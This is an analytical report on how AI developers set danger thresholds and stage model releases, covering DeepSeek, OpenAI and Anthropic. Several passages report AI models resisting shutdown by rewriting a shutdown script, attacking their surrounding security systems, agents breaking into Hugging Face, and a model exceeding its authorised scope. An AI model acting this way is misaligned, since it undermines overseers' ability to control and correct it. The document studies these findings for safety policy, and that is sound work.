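Unlike the developers in the model, real developers use many of the same tests, so their errors are probably related, and a majority could make the same mistake. They also profit from releasing models, which pushes their estimates upwards. Once one developer has released a model, withholding an equivalent one prevents much less harm.

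*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that independent action is usually harmful, and argues that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their case. They concede only that it is unclear whether conformity would have made the past better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected, but reply that people may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that past societies often discouraged it too strongly.

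The historical argument is weaker for open weights than for most independent action, because a developer that releases them by mistake can't take them back. If several rivals have held back equivalent models, a developer that wants to publish its own should try to find out why. The rivals may only be protecting their sales, but they may also have found a danger that the developer's tests missed.

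## At what thresholds do developers restrict a release?

Many leading developers have set thresholds that define in advance when a model is too dangerous. This helps when several developers could each publish such a model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared twelve published safety policies in 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the twelve contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine set conditions for halting a release. METR also found that each policy took its own approach, so two developers that both have a threshold for cyberattacks may restrict very different models.

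### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A *risk threshold* is a level of likelihood and severity of harm above which a release is unacceptable. For example, a regulator might forbid any release that raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability that triggers safeguards or limits on release. A developer might require stricter filters once its model can guide a novice through a specific laboratory procedure.

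Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

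Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model precisely. Testers can measure its capabilities much more reliably, so developers mostly use capability thresholds. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mainly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that harm was. They point out that a company that ignores likelihood can set its thresholds too strictly. It could also set them too loosely if it underestimates how many attackers would use a more capable model.

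They therefore advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a release. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide what equipment all plants must have.

This approach makes different dangers comparable. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biology separately may accept a hundred times more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Under this approach, a company must also set its limit on risk before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it is less tempted to call whatever risk it finds acceptable. But once it can no longer adjust the limit, it has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them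 until the estimates improve.

Some governments also set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can calculate this before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination.

### From acceptable damage to a test score

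A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $100 million a year in additional expected damage from criminals using a new model against medium-sized companies. Without the model, criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Every percentage point that the model adds to the success rate then means 20 more successes a year, or $20 million in damage. The model can therefore raise the success rate by at most five points, to 15 per cent, without exceeding the limit.

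The developer can't measure criminals' success rate before release, so it asks experts to estimate the rate from the hardest hacking task a model can reliably complete. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it.

| Hardest task completed | Estimated success rate of attacks | Damage added, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12% | 40 |
| 4 hours | 15% | 100 |
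| 12 hours | 22% | 240 |

A model that reliably completes four-hour tasks is exactly at the limit, so four-hour tasks become the capability threshold. Above that threshold, safeguards have to keep the added damage within the limit. A model that completes twelve-hour tasks would add $240 million in damage without safeguards, so the developer could release it only if safeguards prevented at least 58 per cent of that damage.

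The threshold depends on several judgements. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000, each percentage point costs $100 million, and even the model limited to one-hour tasks is far over the limit. The experts may also be wrong about how well test results predict success against real companies. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't encourage more people to try. A cautious developer would set its threshold below four hours to allow for these errors, but no formula determines how far below.

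Choosing the $100 million figure requires a different kind of judgement, because evidence cannot show how much damage is acceptable. Someone has to weigh the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of safeguards, and decide how to treat the uncertainty in each. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make this choice, because the people who would suffer the damage have no say in a company's decision.

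### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic measure

None of the three largest Western developers has published a derivation like this for its misuse thresholds. They describe in words what a model would have to be able to do, or what harm it would have to cause. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the companies' cyberattack thresholds. The table adds the companies' thresholds for biological misuse.

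| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: attacks well-protected targets with little or no human help | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None since version 3.0, in February |
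| Biological weapons | High: helps people with basic training to create a known threat. Critical: helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new one | Adds expected harm at severe scale by helping attackers with low to medium resources | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
| Baseline | Tools of 2021 for High in biology, none stated for cyberattacks | A world without generative AI, for cyberattacks | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons |
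| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A review before release of the evidence that risks are under control | Protections against known weapons stay at least as strong, and the company reports the remaining risk |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are capability thresholds, because they depend only on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's is closer to a risk threshold, because it refers to expected harm. Suppose both companies had a model that could carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected networks, and each offered it only to fifty vetted security firms. OpenAI's model would be rated High whoever could use it. Google DeepMind could argue that its model added little expected harm, because so few firms had access. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

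Including access in the definition is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check. An independent tester could establish whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. To dispute Google DeepMind's conclusion, the tester would also need to estimate the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage, and decide what "severe" means. OpenAI's wording leaves less room for interpretation, though people could still disagree about which targets are "reasonably hardened".

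Anthropic once planned a cyber threshold for models that could automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but version 2.2 of its policy described the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards as "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling either. The company still tests its models for hacking ability, but Anterola and colleagues found no commitment to act on the results.

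A company can restrict a model without a threshold. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, although its policy had no cyber threshold at the time. But outsiders had no way to predict this restriction, and they can't tell whether Anthropic will restrict the next model with the same abilities in the same way.

These policies may soon change. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that on 18 November the company described how it manages risk from training to deployment and said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards.

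### A common minimum for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers adopt the same minimum threshold and measure it the same way, though each company could set a stricter one. The common unit would be the expected yearly damage that a model adds under a given form of access. Auditors could then compare an ability described by OpenAI with a harm described by Google DeepMind.

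An auditor would estimate this damage from a model's test results, using the method Anterola and colleagues applied to Mythos, and compare it with their limit of $1 billion a year. A company could stay below the limit by releasing a less capable model, adding safeguards or giving fewer people access.

They think agreement is realistic at the level of OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single threshold, which describe roughly the same harm. They see no prospect of agreement on OpenAI's Critical level, because neither of the other companies has an equivalent.

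The $1 billion figure would make a poor trigger with Anterola and colleagues' current inputs, because under public access even a model that never completes a simulated network attack exceeds it. A separate limit for serious attacks on companies and infrastructure would probably work better. The researchers don't intend the calculation to decide releases by itself. For now, the more useful part of their proposal is the requirement that developers disclose the assumptions behind their thresholds in a form that others could compare.

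They propose no number for biological weapons. They suggest a different kind of threshold for models that automate AI research, where the danger doesn't come from one type of attack. An auditor would measure the pace of AI progress, establish the trend, and check whether a new model departs from it.

### DeepSeek's three levels

Most of these policies apply mainly to models that the developer runs on its own servers. DeepSeek, which normally publishes its models' weights, needed a policy for models it can't withdraw after release. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of how it will manage "systemic risks". According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek must separately approve the publication of a model's weights, even if it has already approved the model for its website and API.

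DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore face strict conditions if it is unusually good at, say, finding software flaws.

| Level in a risk area | Ability compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
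|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| 2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee. DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages |
| 3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for level 2, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

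The red lines are outcomes that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin for a level 3 model, it won't publish the weights. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek could then delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It could also keep selling access through its own servers if the model passed the separate assessment for that kind of access.

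Alibaba and Tencent, which compete with DeepSeek, have released models with reduced hacking ability, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Limiting a model this way keeps most of its benefits available to people who want to run it themselves, but someone may be able to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

#### Testing without filters

DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish with its online service's filters removed, because the download doesn't include them. In an outside evaluation published shortly before the policy, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that the model did so in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

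Testing the model without its filters doesn't show the worst an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can also retrain the model. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would give DeepSeek a better estimate of the margin a level 3 model needs.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Liu cites DeepSeek's example of a model that can deceive people but does not tend to. This difference matters a great deal for an AI system acting on its own, but much less for misuse of open weights, because the user supplies the intention and can retrain the model's tendencies.

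#### Who decides that the margin is large enough

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model's safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This protects the test results from commercial pressure, but the committee that interprets them includes people from the teams that build and sell the model.

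DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. It sets no numerical limits, so two careful committees could interpret the same test results differently and disagree about whether a margin was sufficient. DeepSeek will explain in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the weights, but it has not promised to publish the full analysis of the margin.

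Most Chinese developers have not provided even a short explanation. The Bulgarian article cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31 models.

### Levels that move with the frontier

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's level can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 on a test of a dangerous ability, and the best open and closed models each improve by 10 points every six months. The last column shows a fixed threshold of 50 for comparison.

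| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Level of the model scoring 60 | Fixed threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 45 | 60 | 3 | Crossed |
| July 2027 | 55 | 70 | 2 | Crossed |
| January 2028 | 65 | 80 | 1 | Crossed |

The model goes from the strictest treatment to the lightest within a year. The policy may therefore mainly delay the release of a model that DeepSeek can't publish at level 3. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap persists, most models would leave level 3 within months.

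There is a good argument for this. By January 2028, misusers can already download a model that scores 65, so DeepSeek would prevent very little harm by withholding one that scores 60. Defenders would also have had a year to prepare by then.

But the strongest open model might itself be unacceptably dangerous. Suppose DeepSeek's red line corresponds to a score of 58. The model scores above that on all three dates, yet in January 2028 it is at level 1, where the policy doesn't require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's ordinary evaluation might still reveal the problem, but the model's level would not. By releasing such a model openly, one reckless developer could therefore lower the requirements for every other developer using the same system. DeepSeek could reduce this danger by requiring a red-line analysis at every level once the strongest open model came close to a red line.

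The policy also leaves open which closed models count. ChinaTechNews describes the reference as leading models that people can use through an API, while Liu refers more broadly to frontier models offered through controlled channels. Suppose the best model on general sale scores 60, and another, available only to vetted partners, scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at level 3 if only the model on sale counts, and at level 2 if both do. The stricter interpretation, which counts only the model on sale, makes more sense for misuse, because most attackers can't get access to the model that scores 80.

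Fixed thresholds avoid these problems. The result of OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, for example, doesn't depend on what its rivals release. But once all of a company's new models exceed a fixed threshold, the company needs a second, higher one to decide which of them need more protection. A company may also end up restricting capabilities that anyone can get by downloading another model, which is why several have added clauses about competitors.

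A threshold can shift slightly even if its wording stays the same. If companies protect their networks better, a "reasonably hardened" target will be harder to attack in 2028 than in 2025, so a model will have to be more capable to meet OpenAI's definition. This is probably desirable, because the danger also depends on the defences, but a developer comparing test results across years has to use the same targets.

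A fixed threshold is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to require careful analysis, while a comparison with existing models is better for estimating how much harm the developer could prevent by withholding the new one. A developer could therefore use a fixed threshold to decide whether to do the analysis, and make the comparison as part of it.

### Lower triggers for open weights

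DeepSeek took its categories of red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The November 2026 framework for open-weight models by Concordia AI and Z.AI uses the same red lines, along with "yellow lines", early warnings that a developer should strengthen its precautions. Tse and colleagues judge how close a model is to a line by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope.

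Some propose lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't make up for what its tests missed once it has published the weights.

The earlier calculation, with its limit of $100 million, gives a rough idea of how much lower the threshold for open weights would be. Anterola and colleagues guess that open weights cause twice as much harm as public access through the developer's servers. A model that completes four-hour hacking tasks would then add $200 million in damage instead of $100 million, twice the limit. One that completes one-hour tasks would add $80 million, which is still acceptable. The threshold for open weights would therefore lie between one and four hours. If filters on the closed model prevented half of the added damage, its threshold would rise well beyond four hours, and the gap would widen.

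With a lower trigger, more open models would need the extensive analysis and some would never be released. Tse and colleagues limit this burden by applying their framework only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the current frontier. That exempts most small projects, but the threshold again moves as the frontier advances, so a model could fall outside the framework just because it is a year old.

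The framework doesn't list loss of control over AI systems among the risks that open release makes worse. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI's own shutdown test may be early evidence, because the unfiltered model, which is the version people download, tried to avoid being switched off more than three times as often as the filtered one. The test covers a single behaviour in an artificial setting, so it doesn't show that open models are likely to escape control, but it supports DeepSeek's decision to test for loss of control before publishing weights.

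### When tests can't settle the question

A developer sometimes can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50 per cent on a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 45 out of 100. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be from about 35 to 55 per cent. The developer needs a rule for such cases, and the rule affects how well it will test the model.

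If the developer treats the threshold as crossed only when the whole range is above 50 per cent, this model passes. Many models that are more dangerous would also pass if their tests were too small to rule out a score below 50 per cent, so a developer in a hurry would have no reason to test further. A precautionary rule treats the threshold as crossed unless the whole range is below it. Under that rule this model needs safeguards, but the developer can try to avoid them by testing more thoroughly. If the model then solved 450 tasks out of 1,000, the range would narrow to 42–48 per cent and the model would pass.

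More tests can't remove every doubt about what a model can do, because the model may do better with tools that the testers didn't have, or the tasks may not resemble real attacks. Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty with Claude Opus 4, and released it under the company's stricter protections even though it hadn't established that the model needed them.

A precaution is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the burden it imposes. Suppose stricter filters on a hosted model impose a loss of 2 units, in staff time and refused requests from legitimate users, and would prevent a loss of 40 units if the model is dangerous. The developer should add them if the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. It can relax them later if better evidence shows that the model is safe.

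For open weights, the equivalent precaution is usually to keep the weights private. If that sacrifices benefits worth 10 and prevents the same loss of 40, it is worthwhile only when the chance of danger exceeds 25 per cent. But publication may also make the loss larger, because the developer can't stop the misuse once it has begun. If the loss is 200, the threshold falls back to 5 per cent. The loss of large benefits is therefore not enough to justify publishing when the danger is uncertain.

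DeepSeek's rule for level 3 puts the burden of proof on the people who want to publish. They must document a margin, which a poor test can't establish, so uncertainty counts against them. But a model gets the lightest treatment, level 1, if it appears to be weaker than the best open one, and testers who don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities could put it there by mistake. DeepSeek would therefore do well to apply the precautionary rule to the choice of level too, and treat a model as level 2 unless tests clearly show that it is weaker.

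Precaution can also make a threshold less informative. If a company classifies every new model as dangerous because it can't rule out the danger, customers and regulators can't tell which models worry its testers most. The company could avoid this by publishing its best estimate next to the classification. It would also have to explain what the classification changes. For example, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 on sale although it said it couldn't confidently rule out that the model could seriously help a state weapons programme.

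### Changing the threshold as models approach it

Developers write their own thresholds and can change them, and they are most tempted to do so when a threshold would delay a valuable product. Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category in February 2026. Two months later, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. A firm threshold would have been most useful then. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the category to avoid its consequences, and Anthropic restricted Mythos anyway.

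A company can also have good reasons to change a threshold. It may learn that an ability it feared hardly helps attackers, or that defenders have caught up. Koessler and colleagues expect some thresholds to be too strict because companies ignored how unlikely the harm was, and keeping those thresholds would deny people useful models for no benefit. Researchers learn so much each year that a company that never revised its thresholds would probably be ignoring evidence.

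Outsiders need a way to distinguish these revisions from convenient ones. An explicit risk threshold helps because the company can then raise a capability threshold only by identifying which estimate has changed. In the earlier example, it could argue that new data show 1,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000, so the $100 million limit would allow the success rate to rise by ten percentage points instead of five. Critics could check those data. With only a verbal description of a dangerous ability, the company could change the wording without saying which fact had changed.

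A company could also announce a new threshold before it tests the next model, or apply both the old and new thresholds to that model and publish the results. If the model crosses only the old threshold, readers will know that the revision made the release possible and can examine the company's reasons for the change.

Pressure does not always lead to weaker rules. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 for more time to improve its safeguards. But she doubts that companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek has not announced that it will withhold the weights of any particular model, so its policy has not yet been tested by such a conflict.

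## How does a staged release work, and what justifies the next stage?

Developers can use a threshold to decide when to restrict a model, but they must also decide when to lift the restriction. In a staged release, they widen access in steps and decide on each step after seeing the results of the last one. If they would go ahead regardless of the results, the stages only delay the release.

### GPT-2 in 2019

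OpenAI made an early attempt at a staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text. It was weak by today's standards, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four sizes of the model and published the smallest first. The last column shows how credible people found each model's text in a Cornell University survey.

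| Released in 2019 | Number of weights | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between the releases. Staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, studied ways to detect machine-written text, and worked with four research institutions that were studying the model's effects. On the forums they saw some discussion of misuse, which they attributed to press coverage, but the people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Staff acknowledged that they could not observe states or sophisticated criminals this way.

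Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI had said in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If 1 post in 100 is machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5 per cent of both human and machine posts, about 84 per cent of the posts it flags will be human-written.

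OpenAI still released the largest model. In August it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plan, but it had not said how serious either would have to be. By November other organisations had released larger models, so withholding this one would have prevented little. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release. It also wrote that the small rise in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it more inclined to publish. But the total rise since the May model was 0.84, over four times as large, so here too small steps had added up.

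OpenAI published weights at every stage, so it could not reverse any of them. Developers now more often widen access to a single model in stages, and can go back a stage as long as the weights stay private. But weights can leak, as Solaiman reports happened with Stable Diffusion 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted model.

### From vetted testers to open weights

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab proposed that developers choose, at each step, the most open form of access that the evidence supports. Developers would ask whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for example whether organisations can repair their software quickly. Readiness can change while the model stays the same, so a developer might later publish a model that it holds back today.

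*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises developers to decide explicitly at each major stage whether to proceed or stop, and to serve a model from their own computers before publishing its weights. It also advises them to record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice.

A developer could apply this advice with criteria like these.

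| Stage | Evidence to collect | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | What the model can do at worst; how often hired attackers get past the safeguards | The remaining risk is below a limit set in advance | Attackers keep getting dangerous help, or the model exceeds its instructions |
| Trusted access for defenders | Flaws found and repaired; misuse of vetted accounts | Defenders have installed the most urgent repairs, and the public version's safeguards pass outside tests | Repairs fall far behind discoveries, or partners leak access |
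| Public access with monitoring | Misuse detected and missed; legitimate requests refused | Misuse stays within the limit as the number of users grows | A serious incident occurs, or misuse outgrows the staff who handle it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers' training changes refusals and abilities | The model would add an acceptable risk even without safeguards | Retraining produces dangerous abilities or defeats the monitoring |
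| Open weights | Modified copies; reported misuse | There is no further stage, but the results inform the next model | The developer can only withhold later models |

"Stop" can mean staying at the present stage, returning to an earlier one or releasing a weaker version. As with risk thresholds, the developer should choose the limits before it sees the results.

Most of these steps change who can use the model, but the last one, publishing the weights, also removes the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model for help with a certain kind of fraud during a year of public access. Without safeguards, the model would give useful help to 500 of them, but filters and account closures reduce this to 10. The developer has seen the model help only 10 people, but with the published weights it would help 500 of the same 1,000. People who had stayed away because of the monitoring would add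 to that number.

A year of hosted access without incident is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. It still shows what people want to do with the model, which laboratory tests cannot show, so Barrett and colleagues' advice to host a model first is sound. But the developer also needs worst-case tests without the safeguards.

A developer doesn't have to take every model through all five stages. If a model is clearly weaker than existing open ones, the added months would mostly delay its benefits. Thinking Machines Lab relied on pre-release tests for Inkling. Besides FAR.AI's work on weapons and hacking, it had Scale AI look for general misuse, Handshake AI test conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research look for scheming and sabotage.

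### What a quiet trial can show

Suppose 10,000 people use a model for a month and none of them causes a serious incident. If each user independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of a month without incidents is

(1 − p)^10,000.

If a trial with 10,000 users records no incidents, it rules out monthly rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no incidents is about 5 per cent. A rate of 3 in 10,000 remains possible, and among 100 million users it would mean 30,000 incidents a month. For a trial with n users and no incidents, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. If the developer notices only half of all incidents, the limit doubles.

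The same formula gives the chance that a trial reveals a harm at all.

| True rate of incidents | Among 100 million users | Chance of at least one in a trial of 10,000 | In a trial of 100,000 | In a trial of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This is an argument for widening access gradually. A developer that has seen no incidents among 10,000 users has to allow for 30,000 incidents if it expands straight to 100 million users, but only about 30 if it expands to 100,000 first. If there are again no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate falls tenfold, so the developer can expand to 1 million users and still allow for only about 30. Four such steps take it from 10,000 users to 100 million.

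Thirty cases of fraud may be acceptable if they help a developer learn about a harm, but even one attempted biological attack would not be. The developer therefore cannot use trials on the public to establish the risk of such an attack, and has to rely on capability tests and estimates of how many people would attempt one.

These calculations also assume that the people in the trial resemble the people who come later, but in a vetted trial they don't. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use the model for an attack, and identity checks turn away 99 per cent of these attackers. A trial with 10,000 vetted users then has about a 1 per cent chance of including an attacker, while public access for 100 million people would include 10,000 attackers. The vetted trial will almost certainly see no attacks, even if the model is dangerous. In the earlier example of staged release, the trial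 needed at least a 37 per cent chance of revealing the danger.

Trials with vetted users are much better at revealing accidents than misuse, because an AI agent can delete the wrong files or enter the wrong network even when its user means well. To learn about misuse at this stage, the developer has to pay people to attack the safeguards. These tests show how often a determined attacker succeeds, but the developer still has to estimate how many such attackers there are.

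### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company had used it. The model had shown signs of very strong general abilities during training, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that they then found the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic decided against a general release largely because of this ability, although its safety policy did not require the restriction.

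On 7 April Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to defenders. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the start, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic said it would offer models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

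Partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It added that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, many in power, water and healthcare, and said that it still had to develop those safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

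One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Fable 5. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. But the public did not get the abilities that had caused the concern. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Vetted users got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

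This division probably explains the speed. Anthropic had written that it was difficult to make safeguards strong enough to stop attackers but precise enough not to stop defenders. A developer that blocks a whole subject needs much less precision. That is a reasonable way to release the rest of a model's abilities, but Anthropic's posts in May and June gave no measurable standard for "strong enough" safeguards, so readers could not use the posts to check whether Fable 5 had met one.

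On 12 June, soon after the public release, the White House banned foreign nationals from using both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security companies' frustration with the suspension. A developer that hosts its model can reverse a release stage within days, but defenders who rely on the model then lose access too.

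By late August Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 again. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that defenders could use its security abilities through other companies' products, and that Anthropic had set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers. On 6 October the company opened three access tiers to security professionals who apply and qualify. It moved the Glasswing partners into one tier, Specialized Access.

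### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also began with restrictions inside the company. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

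On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release. A small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and more defenders would follow through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses such work. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the release would start on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and extend to paying ChatGPT users within days.

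OpenAI supported this decision with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters outside the model, account monitoring, and stricter treatment of users it considers risky.

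OpenAI also tested the model's own behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built simulated tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen.

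On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision came after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Vetting users would have been a poor answer to this problem. OpenAI could limit Astra's hacking abilities to trusted defenders because it mainly feared misuse by attackers, but a model that exceeds its authority can do damage even when a trustworthy hospital or bank is using it. A developer therefore has to correct the model or control its actions before widening access at all.

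In November 2026, Business Today, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. It also described a proposal to offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, supports this. A developer that stops a release still has to decide how much to restrict its own staff's use of the model.

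### Do the stages decide anything?

Critics of staged release worry that the stages become formalities. The GPT-2 case supports them to some extent, since OpenAI completed its original release plan despite weak detectors and evidence that extremists could use the model. Fable 5 came out 18 days after Anthropic said that nobody had adequate safeguards. Both companies had reasons for going ahead, but outsiders could not have predicted from their public statements which results would make them stop.

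GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch after a bad test result. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public though no rule required it to. But each decision depended on the judgement of the company's leaders at the time. A stopping rule published in advance would make it harder for later leaders to decide differently and would help outsiders notice if they did.

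*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends auditing models during a staged release and having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. The developer ordinarily makes that choice, so an auditor who publishes unflattering results may lose access to the next model. A board would remove that pressure on auditors. It could also choose a wider range of testers, who would probably discover more of the model's uses.

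### Who gets access first

Early access is also a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller competitor without access could not search its customers' software as thoroughly, no matter how skilled its staff were.

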